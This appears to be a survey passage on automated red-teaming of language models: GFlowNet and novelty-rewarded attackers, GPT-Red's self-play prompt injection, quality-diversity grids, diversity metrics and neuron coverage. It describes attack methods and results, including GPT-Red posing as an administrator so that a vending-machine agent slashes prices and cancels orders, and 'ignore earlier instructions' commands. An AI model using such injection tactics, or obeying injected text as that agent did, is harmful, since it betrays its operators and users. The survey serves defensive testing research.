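R(x) = exp[(1/β) × average of log s(x, y)] × π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

where s(x, y) is the judge's probability that the reply y is toxic, and the average runs over several replies. The last factor favours natural language, and γ controls how strongly. The attacker learns by reducing the loss

L(x) = (log [Z × π(x) / R(x)])²

Z is the total reward of all possible prompts. This sum can't be computed directly, so the method estimates it during training. The loss is zero when π(x) = R(x)/Z, so the attacker writes each prompt with probability equal to its share of the total reward. An attacker that always writes the same prompt has a large loss, because that prompt's probability is far above its share.

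In theory, this target is much the same as the ideal solution to the usual reward. In practice, a GFlowNet differs because it can learn from any prompt, regardless of who wrote it or when. Lee and colleagues train on stored earlier prompts as well as new ones, so the attacker is less likely to forget unusual prompts that succeeded.

The method is still sensitive to β. When β is 1, the attacker asks the three questions in the proportions above, but when β is 0.1, it asks the best question more than 99.9% of the time. The naturalness factor also causes problems. In an example from Lee and colleagues, three prompts had almost equal toxicity scores, but the two longer ones received far less reward because the reference model assigned them much lower probabilities.

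They therefore added a second stage. They collected every first-stage prompt that passed a threshold for both toxicity and naturalness, then trained the original language model to imitate them all, weighting each prompt equally. This stage took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first. The table shows how often each attacker's prompts succeeded against Gemma 2B, the model they trained the attackers against, and three other models.

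| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

This method doesn't measure how much prompts differ, so the kind of variety depends on which prompts earn a reward. Yun and colleagues trained a GFlowNet attacker against a small Qwen model and found that the attacker's prompts were far apart by embedding distance but concentrated in one category of harm. All six examples in the paper are attempts to find out where somebody lives or is staying, and they differ only in wording and details.

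GFlowNets can also collapse during training. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) say in *Stable-GFlowNet* that noisy rewards make this worse. They remove Z, the total reward across all prompts, from the calculation by comparing prompts in pairs. If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, whatever Z is. They report strong results for both success and variety.

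### Choosing the goals first

If an attacker keeps trying to elicit one kind of harm, its designers can give it a list of others. Beutel and colleagues first have a language model produce many goals, then train a single attacker to achieve them in different ways. For example, OpenAI describes asking GPT-4 Turbo to brainstorm kinds of illicit advice, such as how to steal a car, and then training an attacker to trick ChatGPT into giving each kind.

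The goals can come from a short prompt with a few examples, or from an existing collection of human attacks that a language model rewrites as goals. Each goal comes with a criterion, such as "urges daily exercise". A language model acts as judge by answering a yes-or-no question about whether the reply meets the criterion, and its probability of "yes" is the score. The full reward is

R = R_success × R_example × R_difference × R_length

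R_example is higher when the attack is similar to a sample attack for its goal, which helps keep attacks for different goals distinct. R_length penalises long attacks, because the attacker had learned to appear more diverse by adding arbitrary text.

R_difference is the novelty reward. The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, sees its earlier ones, and earns more for an attempt that is unlike them:

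R_difference = 1 − (similarity to the most similar earlier attempt)

Before measuring similarity, Beutel and colleagues find the directions in which the goals in a batch differ and remove them from each attack's embedding, so that what remains should reflect the attack's style rather than its subject. Without this step, two requests for a satirical newspaper column, each about a different harm, would count as different even though they use the same trick.

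The trained attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and were tested on GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the jailbreak results, averaged over ten attempts at each goal. The last column measures how much the attacks differ in style, where 0 means identical.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.05 |
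| Novelty rewards | 69% | 0.21 |
| Goals, no reward for difference | 89% | 0.31 |
| Goals, reward for overall difference | 86% | 0.38 |
| Goals, reward for difference of style | 79% | 0.48 |

The success rate of novelty rewards varied enormously between training runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points.

The table overstates the effect of the list of goals because it counts an attack as successful if OpenAI's general moderation model flagged the reply. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether attacks had achieved their assigned goals, only 15% had for the version without a reward for difference, and 3% for the versions with one. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation model and ignore the goal. R_success for jailbreaks was the average of the moderation score and the goal score, so an attack that ignored its goal could still earn half the maximum reward.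 Multiplying the two scores, as Wang and colleagues did with theirs, would have given such an attack almost no reward.

The problem did not arise with prompt injections, because the criterion was the only measure of success. No general judge can recognise a prompt injection, since whether a response is a failure depends on who asked for it. For example, a model that answers like a pirate has failed if the instruction came from a web page instead of the user. Beutel and colleagues trained the attacker to hide instructions in web pages and tested it on text returned by other software tools. The version with the style reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting alone.

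This is the only one of the five methods that directly rewards a change of tactic, although its measure of style almost certainly also picks up some differences in wording. It can also test for new kinds of failure, because each new goal comes with its own criterion. But the goals come from a language model or an existing dataset before the attacker has tried anything on the target, so they won't include failures that nobody has thought of.

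### Retraining the target

Yun and colleagues keep the attacker's reward the same and change the target. They train a GFlowNet attacker for a while, collect the prompts that worked and fine-tune the target to refuse them, so that those prompts and similar ones no longer earn a reward. Before each new round, they reset the attacker to its original state and empty its store of prompts so that it doesn't keep trying the old attacks. At the end, they train one attacker on the successful prompts from every round.

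Active Attacks compares its attacker with an ordinary GFlowNet by fine-tuning a separate copy of the target on each attacker's prompts, then testing each copy against the other attacker. With the small Qwen model as the target, 31.28% of the new method's attacks got past the defence built from the GFlowNet's prompts, while 0.07% of the GFlowNet's attacks got past the other defence. The abstract describes this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but dividing by a number so close to zero exaggerates the gain. Averaged over all four targets, the figures were 28% and 0.2%. The extra fine-tuning added about 6% to the training time.

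Changing the target doesn't always prevent collapse. Tava also trained the target to refuse during the attack, but the attacker still produced less varied attacks over time. The two studies differ in many ways, but one plausible explanation for the different outcomes is that Tava kept training the same attacker, while Yun and colleagues started each round with a new one and pooled the results.

The new method mainly varies the subject of its attacks. Most of the attacks that Yun and colleagues print are short, plain questions with no trick in them. Their examples cover six of Llama Guard's eleven categories of harm, while earlier methods each stayed in one. The evidence for one of the six, "specialized advice", is weak because the example asks about the standard treatment for tetanus, and the target answers much as a medical textbook would. Variety stopped growing after about five rounds,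 which they take to mean that a few rounds are enough. It could equally mean that the search had run out of what this attacker and judge could find.

### Self-play and GPT-Red

In self-play, two models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI used it to train GPT-Red, an attacker that starts from the company's GPT-5.5 model and specialises in prompt injection. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. According to *GPT-Red*, each round goes as follows:

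1. Choose a task, such as researching a question on the web or fixing a program, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. Choose one place where the attacker may write, such as a search result, an e-mail or a file, and give it a goal, such as getting the defender to leak simulated private data or delete a folder.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the defender, see how it reacts and submit a final version.
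4. Check that the attack keeps to the rules. If it doesn't, it earns nothing.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and completes the task.
7. Update both models.

The defender has to complete its task, because otherwise it could become safe by ignoring everything it reads. The attacker can do only what a real outsider could. For example, it can change the text of a web page but not how the defender's search tool works.

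OpenAI built most of these environments from tasks it already used to train its models. They cover web browsing, e-mail and calendars, programming, and software that calls other software. Some of the attacks are images, such as a doctored receipt or an advertisement on a web page.

The reward has no term for novelty, and in early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. In one test, an attacker trained against nine fixed models, and attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that it had adapted to each. Attackers trained against defenders that didn't learn were more likely to collapse than those trained in self-play, and did worse against models not used in their training.

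OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of *GPT-Red* reported that the model found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios came from a public prompt-injection contest that OpenAI had rebuilt internally, and GPT-Red had not trained on them. The 84% reflects both GPT-Red's training and its chance to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, without any special training, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could test its drafts first.

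GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. In a separate test on a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

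OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which come in the chat itself, succeeded against the trained model. But when OpenAI held back the strongest attacks or whole types of task from training, the model resisted only between just over half and 89% of indirect injections, which are hidden in material it reads.

Self-play rewards new tactics indirectly, because an attack stops earning reward once the defenders learn to resist it. Early in training, GPT-Red used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions, but it later turned to more elaborate deceptions, including text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. The failures did not change in the same way, because success always meant achieving a goal that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks,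 so it may miss weaknesses that an attacker could find by building up a request over a long conversation.

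## What do hand-chosen categories hide?

People choose the categories of a quality-diversity grid before the search starts, so a search can fill every cell and still miss failures that fit none of them. Several different failures can also end up in the same cell.

Suppose the testers of the publisher's chatbot choose two harms and two tactics, and the search finds a successful attack for every combination.

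| | Storytelling | Change of format |
|---|---|---|
| Spoilers | A bedtime story in which the detective explains the case | The last chapter as a crossword |
| Insults | A villain who mocks the reader | A rude limerick about the reader |

A tester then asks for the prologue to an imaginary sequel, and the chatbot names the murderer as background. In the bedtime story, the chatbot dropped its instructions because it was playing a character, but in the prologue it was still trying to follow them and didn't recognise that background can give away an ending. The two failures need different fixes, but both attacks belong in the cell for spoilers and storytelling. That cell keeps only one attack, so the search discards the other.

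In a third story, the chatbot recommends a book that doesn't exist. The grid has no row for made-up books. The nearest cell is again spoilers and storytelling, and the judge gives the reply a low score because it reveals no ending. The search discards this attack too, and coverage stays at 100%.

### How attacks end up in cells

Real grids work much the same way. Wang and colleagues have a language model label each prompt with one of eleven attack styles, and its instructions include no option for "none of these". They file each prompt in their archive under the most probable risk category and style, however low those probabilities are.

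Many attacks also fit more than one category. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents a search for prompt injections that works through PIAtlas, a published taxonomy with 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The paper cites the taxonomy's finding that the median injection in curated collections combines three techniques from two classes. Assigning such an attack to a single category loses most of the information about how it works.

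### Where the lists come from

Rainbow Teaming's ten risk categories expand on Llama Guard's list. Samvelyan and colleagues hand-wrote the examples that guide the mutator for the ten attack styles. Wang and colleagues took their 14 risk categories from a later version of Llama Guard, so any harm that Meta left out of that list is also missing from their grid.

They took their attack styles from Rainbow Teaming but added one, the "straightforward request", which states what the attacker wants without disguise. Rainbow Teaming has no category for this, so a blunt request that worked would have to go under slang, role play or another trick. Most of the successful attacks that Yun and colleagues print are short, plain questions, so blunt requests do work on some models.

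*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) uses three axes: the prompt's strategy, its length, and its encoding, which is a way of disguising the text, such as a simple cipher. The six strategies come from jailbreak patterns often reported in earlier papers, so the search can combine known tactics but can't add a seventh strategy. No axis covers the type of harm, because every attack carries the same vague placeholder request.

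The search found different weak points in different models. The best attacks on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash used different strategies and scored 0.8 out of 1, while no attack scored above 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models were already old when the paper came out. The scores are rough because the judge checks only for phrases typical of a refusal. Mitra estimates from a sample of 50 responses that the judge is wrong about 12% of the time.

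*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) crosses 12 risk categories with 9 capabilities. A list of harmful topics would leave out some of these risks, such as over-refusal (a model turns down harmless requests) and permission creep (an AI agent takes on more access than its task needs). Each capability is a skill that a test exercises, such as reasoning or using tools properly. A prompt injection could therefore count as a failure to follow the right instructions or as a misuse of tools, depending on the test.

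The team at Microsoft Research drew 4,090 starting cases from published benchmarks, two security catalogues (MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications), and cases it wrote or curated itself. Each test has one main risk and one main capability, and can have extra tags.

| Method | Axes | Cells | Main source of the categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | Risk, attack style | 10 × 10 = 100 | Llama Guard's risks, expanded; styles with handwritten examples |
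| Wang and colleagues | Risk, attack style | 14 × 11 = 154 | Llama Guard 3; Rainbow Teaming's styles plus one |
| Mitra | Strategy, encoding, length | 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 | Jailbreak patterns reported in earlier papers |
| CART | Risk, capability | 12 × 9 = 108 | The team's default lists, which users can change |

All four grids start from problems that somebody had already described, so they have no place for a failure that nobody has thought of. CART's grid is the broadest because it includes failures of usefulness and failures that arise only when a model acts as an agent.

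### Adding axes

Designers can separate different failures by adding an axis, but each new axis multiplies the number of cells by the number of values on it. With ten values per axis, two axes make 100 cells, three make 1,000 and four make 10,000. Rainbow Teaming ran for 2,000 iterations, an average of 20 attempts for each of its 100 cells. A third axis with ten values would require 20,000 iterations to keep that average.

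CART also has 12 strategies for writing tests, such as putting the model under pressure or splitting a goal into smaller parts. Combining them with the risks and capabilities gives 1,296 combinations. The experiments on text-only models ran for 1,000 rounds each, so none of them could have tried every combination.

Adding an axis can lower coverage even if the attacks stay the same. The conference abstract of Mitra's paper lists only strategy and encoding, which would make a grid of 36 cells. The full paper reports at least ten strategy-and-encoding pairs for each model, or 28% of that grid. With length as a third axis, it reports coverage of 36 out of 216 cells, or 16.7%.

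Some of the empty cells may be impossible to fill. "Encoding" is both one of the six strategies and an axis, so the grid includes cells for attacks that have encoding as their strategy but use no encoding. Coverage levelled off after about 20 generations, which Mitra takes as a sign that the search had converged, but the search may also have run out of cells that its templates could reach.

In the chatbot example, an axis for the cause of the failure would separate the bedtime story from the prologue. But the made-up book would still have no row, because subdividing the existing categories doesn't add a missing one.

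### Measuring diversity

Coverage counts a category as reached after a single success. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a red-teaming system for AI agents, also measures how evenly the successes are spread. It classifies each success by its consequence, the method of injection and the place where the attacker put the instructions, then calculates two scores for each classification:

normalised entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K) / ln K

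Gini–Simpson index = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²)

Here K is the number of categories and p₁ to p_K are the shares of successes in each. Both scores are 0 when every success is in the same category. The table shows two invented attackers with 100 successes each and ten possible categories.

| Successes | Categories reached | Normalised entropy | Gini–Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A: 25 in each of four categories | 4 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
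| Attacker B: 91 in one category, 1 in each of the others | 10 of 10 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Coverage ranks B first, although 91 of its 100 successes are in one category. Entropy and the Gini–Simpson index both rank A first. *ASPIRE* uses these two scores together because entropy falls when an attacker ignores whole categories, as A does, while a few stray successes like B's hardly raise the Gini–Simpson index.

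The size of the categories also matters. Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other prompt-injection attackers on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for AI agents, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The table leaves out one of the three, AutoDojo, because AutoDojo skips the largest and hardest part of AgentDojo. The table shows success rates when each attacker has the same amount of computing.

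| Attacker | Classes | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 6 of 6 | 31 of 34 | 78 of 132 | 42.9% |
| PIMiner | 6 of 6 | 22 of 34 | 48 of 132 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 6 of 6 | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 | 84.1% |

All three attackers in the table cover every class, but Climbing the Hill, which has by far the highest success rate, covers only 29% of sub-techniques. More than 99% of its successes include a claim of authority, so its apparent full coverage of classes comes from adding other elements to the same basic tactic.

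AutoPI has an advantage in this comparison because it works through the same taxonomy used for scoring. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this and tried to check for it. They labelled every attacker's successes afterwards from the text alone, ignoring the intended technique. They also compared samples of equal size, since an attacker with more successes tends to reach more techniques. With 98 successes each, AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5.

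They then measured the distances between embeddings of the attacks, which doesn't involve the taxonomy. Over all the tests, PIMiner's attacks were about as diverse as AutoPI's according to one embedding model and more diverse according to another. When they left out the tests that a standard, fixed injection could pass, AutoPI's attacks were more diverse according to both models. Which attacker looks more diverse can therefore depend on whether diversity is measured by counting techniques or by embedding distance, and on which embedding model is used.

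Studies also disagree about how diverse Rainbow Teaming's prompts are. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for running many published attacks, reports a diversity score of 0.787 for PAIR and less than 0.001 for Rainbow Teaming, which means that Rainbow Teaming's prompts were almost identical. Samvelyan and colleagues had found Rainbow Teaming more diverse than PAIR. With the same mutator for both methods, they measured a self-BLEU of 0.51 for Rainbow Teaming and 0.74 for PAIR, where a lower score means less overlap. The two teams probably ran the methods differently, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the disagreement.

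Even when two measures change in the same direction, the size of the change can differ. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter from Rainbow Teaming, self-BLEU almost doubled, but BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, rose by only 12%. Prompts in the archive were already fairly close in meaning, so that score had less room to rise.

Word overlap remains common partly because earlier papers used it. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) keeps it as the main measure for comparison with earlier work and puts two embedding distances in an appendix. Its word-overlap score counts only shared single words, so two prompts with the same words in a different order score as identical.

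*Auto-RT* (2025) includes a measure that needs neither categories nor a distance between texts. After a first round of attacks, the researchers add defences based on the strategies that round produced, then attack again. If the second round still succeeds, the attacker can do something the defences don't cover. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but the result depends on the defence. A defence that blocks only exact copies of earlier attacks would make a reworded attack look new.

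### Letting a model choose the axes

Samvelyan and colleagues list their fixed categories as a limitation and suggest discovering categories automatically. Antoine Cully had already tried this in robotics, in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (2019), which introduced AURORA. The robot tries out movements, and an algorithm compresses the resulting sensor data into a few numbers that capture most of the variation. These numbers, called descriptors, become the axes of the search, and the algorithm updates them as the robot produces new data.

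In two experiments, AURORA found a wide range of behaviours without prior knowledge of the robot's body or surroundings. The behaviours were similar to those found with hand-designed descriptors and more varied than those from earlier unsupervised methods. A red-teamer could likewise derive axes of variation by compressing embeddings of a chatbot's replies. However, compression keeps whatever varies most, which might be length or topic, so a rare but serious failure could have almost no influence on the axes.

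Language models can also judge diversity directly. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), Bradley and colleagues used language models to write stories and poems, rate their quality and place them along axes such as the mood of the ending. The search filled more of the chosen space with good texts than simpler methods did, and people's ratings agreed reasonably well with the models'. But people still chose most of the axes. Samvelyan and colleagues point out that this method collects varied outputs from a model, whereas Rainbow Teaming collects varied inputs that make a model fail.

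OMNI (2023), by Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, relies more heavily on the model's judgment. It trains agents in simulated worlds with a huge number of possible tasks, many of them trivial variations on one another. A language model picks tasks that would be interesting to learn next, based on what the agent can already do. Agents trained this way learned more than agents given random tasks or steered only towards tasks on which they were making progress.

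The researchers chose a language model because it has absorbed ideas of what is interesting from human writing. This helps to filter out trivial variations, but it also replaces the designers' ideas with those in the model's training data. In red-teaming, a model that has read thousands of descriptions of role-play jailbreaks will easily recognise a new one, but might dismiss an unfamiliar failure as noise. AURORA's axes depend less on human writing, but a red-teaming version that used an embedding model would depend on that model's training data. The difference between the two embedding models' results for PIMiner shows how much this can matter.

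### Axes from a documented procedure

DeepHyperion (2021), by Zohdinasab, Riccio, Gambi and Tonella, still has people choose the grid's axes but gives them a method for doing so. It tests systems such as a handwritten-digit classifier and a self-driving car in a simulator. Assessors look at sample inputs and describe the differences they notice, such as how bold a digit is. The team groups these descriptions into features, finds a way to calculate each feature, and checks the calculation against human judgments. A MAP-Elites search then fills the grid with inputs that make the system fail or nearly fail.

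The result is a map, readable by developers, of the feature combinations that lead to failures. Others can check where the axes came from, and an assessor may notice a feature that the designers would have missed. But assessors see only the samples they receive, so a feature that doesn't appear in those samples won't become an axis. Describing differences between inputs also doesn't necessarily reveal differences between the causes of failure.

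### The case for hand-chosen axes

People can understand hand-chosen categories and act on them. Mitra argues that labelling each attack with a strategy and an encoding lets a safety team sort the findings and decide what to defend against first. A position in a learned space with hundreds of dimensions doesn't let them do this. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument for their two axes, the harm an attack caused and how it caused it. They also object that prompts far apart in embedding space are not necessarily different attacks.

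Fixed categories also make comparison possible when they are shared, even if they are incomplete. Under one such taxonomy, common agent benchmarks use only two to four of the six classes of prompt injection. By contrast, Damianakis and Psounis report that Google's red-teaming system for Gemini 4 earns rewards for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings, but that Google hasn't published its categories or coverage figures. Outsiders therefore can't compare its coverage with that of other systems.

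Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap. When they replayed the benchmark prompts without adapting them, only three of the nine capabilities had results for all seven models they tested. The gap was visible because someone had already listed the other six capabilities.

Working through a list can even find weaknesses that a free search misses. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in just 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also use that technique but evidently didn't use it enough. Samvelyan and colleagues give a related reason for choosing the cell before writing the prompt: the mutator might otherwise neglect whole categories.

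These advantages apply to failures that somebody has already named, but people can also add categories. Wang and colleagues added straightforward requests to Rainbow Teaming's list of attack styles. CART's results include cases of memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts information an agent stores for later, although the default list of 12 risks has no such category. A readable list makes missing categories easier to add, if somebody looks at the failures that don't fit.

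## Can coverage be measured inside the network?

A tester with access to a model's internals could check which parts of the network the tests have used, instead of relying on hand-chosen categories. Programmers do something similar when they measure line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run in at least one test. Tests can't reveal a mistake in a line they never run, so the lines that haven't run suggest which tests to write next.

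Line coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost all the code runs for every input and the behaviour depends on numbers the network learned in training. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed counting activated neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from the units before it and passes on one number, its activation. In tests on 15 networks, including image classifiers, driving systems and malware detectors, ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code but activated at most a third of the neurons in any network.

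### A network of five neurons

They define neuron coverage as

(number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one test x) / (total number of neurons)

Here out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and t is a threshold the tester picks. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* mistakenly uses "for all" tests instead of "at least one", but the accompanying text makes the meaning clear, and later papers such as *RobOT* (2021) state the formula correctly.

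Pei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces. In the smaller version below, the numbers are invented. Three neurons have an activation of 1 if the picture contains wheels, a nose or something red, and 0 otherwise. Two output neurons then calculate

car score = 2 × wheels + 3 × red

face score = 2 × nose

and the network gives the answer with the higher score. It relies too much on red, perhaps because most of the cars in its training pictures were red.

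| Picture | Wheels | Nose | Red | Car score | Face score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | Car |
| Pale face | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Face |
| Clown with a red nose | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Car |

With a threshold of 0, the red car activates three of the five neurons, which is 60% coverage. The pale face activates the other two, bringing coverage to 100%. The network classifies both images correctly, so a developer who relied on the measure would stop testing. But the network misclassifies a clown as a car. The clown's picture activates no new neurons. The error comes from the combination of a nose and something red, which neuron coverage misses because it counts each neuron separately.

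Pei and colleagues introduced the clown example to show what tests with low coverage are likely to miss, but tests with full coverage can miss it too.

### DeepXplore

A tester also needs to know when an answer is wrong. DeepXplore, the system that Pei and colleagues built, compares several networks trained to do the same job. If two driving networks steer left and a third steers right, at least one of them is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the picture. The search works as follows:

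1. Take an input that all the networks classify in the same way, and pick one of the networks at random.
2. Pick a neuron that no test has activated yet.
3. Calculate how small changes to the input would affect the networks, and change it in the direction that increases the score below.
4. Restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as making a photograph lighter or darker.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the networks disagree, then save the input and start on another.

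score = (the other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ × (the chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the neuron's activation)

The first two terms push the networks towards disagreement, and the last raises coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

For each network, DeepXplore started from 2,000 inputs and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements. In one disagreement, a driving network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right into the guardrail when the photograph was slightly darker.

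The clown problem also occurs in real malware detectors for PDF files. Their ordinary test set of 10,000 files reached 100% neuron coverage, but DeepXplore found between 789 and 1,253 disagreements between the detectors by altering files from that set. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) also reports that faulty behaviour in unusual cases remained undiscovered after coverage reached 100%.

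Pei and colleagues tested whether the coverage term helped by running the search on handwritten digits with and without it. In three runs, the term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They consider this worthwhile because image diversity rose by 7% to 30% and many disagreements can have the same cause. However, they measured diversity as the pixel distance between each new image and its starting image, so the increase shows that the search changed the images more, not that it found faults with different causes.

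Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. Three networks trained on the same pictures of red cars might all mistake the clown for a car.

### Finer ways to divide up a network

DeepGauge is a set of criteria from 2018 for measuring how fully tests exercise each neuron. *TensorFuzz* (2018) describes two of these criteria. K-multisection coverage splits the range of a neuron's activations during training into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If the range is 0 to 10 and k is 5, tests with activations of 1, 3 and 9 reach three of the five sections. Boundary coverage checks whether the tests have pushed each neuron's activation above and below certain bounds. Another criterion, top-k coverage, counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer.

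These criteria are harder to satisfy, but they still treat neurons one at a time. The neurons for noses and for redness each have an activation of 1 for the clown, as they did in the earlier pictures. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes criteria based on how neurons in one layer affect those in the next, which are stricter than neuron coverage and most of its extensions. Covering every combination of activations isn't feasible, because 100 neurons that are either on or off have more than 10³⁰ combinations.

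Surprise adequacy, from 2019, compares a test's whole pattern of activations with the patterns recorded in training. The further a test is from anything in training, the more surprising it is. To measure coverage, the tester splits the range of surprise scores into intervals and counts how many contain at least one test. According to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), the reasoning is that a good set of tests should be surprising compared with the training data.

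This does pick out the clown. If the training data are the red car and the pale face, their patterns, in the order wheels, nose, red, are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The clown's pattern is (0, 1, 1), which is 1 away from the face. But a white car has the pattern (1, 0, 0), which is also 1 away from its nearest neighbour, the red car, and the network classifies it correctly, by 2 to 0. Surprise adequacy therefore gives the same score to a picture that reveals a fault and to one that doesn't, so somebody still has to check the network's answers.

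### The evidence against coverage

Early studies suggested that tests with high coverage found more faults. Researchers often raised coverage by adding adversarial examples, inputs that an algorithm alters slightly until the network gets them wrong. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this made coverage seem a better guide to faults than it was. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples throughout the small regions into which the finer criteria divide a network, while natural inputs were very sparse. An algorithm that searches for errors may also reach new regions, so the faults found are more likely due to the search than to the higher coverage.

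In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test. They modified two standard algorithms for making adversarial examples by adding a term that spreads activation evenly across the neurons in a layer, which raises coverage. By varying the term's weight and other settings, they produced 2,095 sets of 100 images for eight networks that recognise digits, recognise objects or steer cars. They then checked whether sets with higher coverage caused more errors, looked more natural and drew a wider spread of answers from the network. For each of these three measures, they calculated 64 correlations and counted those of at least 0.7 as strong.

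| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Causes errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Looks natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Draws a wide spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

They conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to produce good tests. For errors, this conclusion is stronger than the correlations support. Many of the correlations were weak or not statistically significant, and most of the averages across networks were within 0.1 of zero, so coverage mostly did not predict errors. The average share of images that caused an error did fall from 65% to 35% as they increased the weight of the coverage term, but some of that fall is expected, because an algorithm optimizing for two goals usually does less well at each.

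The third property matters most for a search meant to find varied failures. In a separate experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues altered 300 images of digits, 30 of each, to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make the images look like 8s. An attacker model rewarded only for success similarly converges on one attack.

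They also examined images made by DeepXplore and a similar tool, DeepTest. Many of the driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering labels, although nobody could tell from a white image which way to steer.

*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when developers retrain networks on tests chosen for coverage. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks did not improve as coverage rose, and the coverage-guided tests were less effective than those from an ordinary attack algorithm.

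Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, though they do not call it useless. They add that line coverage in ordinary software may not correlate with finding defects either.

### A criterion that looks at whole layers

Yuan and others responded in 2023 with Neural Coverage, or NLC, which they designed to meet eight requirements. Among other things, a criterion should use the exact activations instead of a threshold, take account of how neurons vary together, and have no settings for the tester to choose. NLC scores each layer by its covariances, which measure how far pairs of neurons rise and fall together:

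score of a layer with m neurons = (1/m²) × (sum of the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons, including each neuron with itself)

The total is the sum over all layers. In its developers' experiments, NLC did better than the earlier criteria.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, argue that NLC isn't a measure of coverage, because adding a test can lower it. In the five-neuron network, the red car and the pale face together score 3.31. Adding the clown lowers the score to 2.23, because covariance is an average and the clown's car score of 3 lies between the other two pictures' scores of 5 and 0. Yuan and others update the score only when it rises, which in this case means ignoring the clown, the only picture that reveals the fault.

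The fix also makes the score depend on the order of the tests. Suppose four tests give a neuron activations of 10, −10, 5 and −5. If 10 and −10 come first, the variance is 100, and the other two would lower it, so the criterion excludes them. If 5 and −5 come first, the criterion includes all four, and the variance is 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for each network and found that the order could reduce NLC by up to 10.42%.

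NLC also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to work out what share of the network is still untested. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network tested, although NLC is supposed to take every layer into account. In the five-neuron example, the output neurons contribute 92% of the 3.31 because their values are larger.

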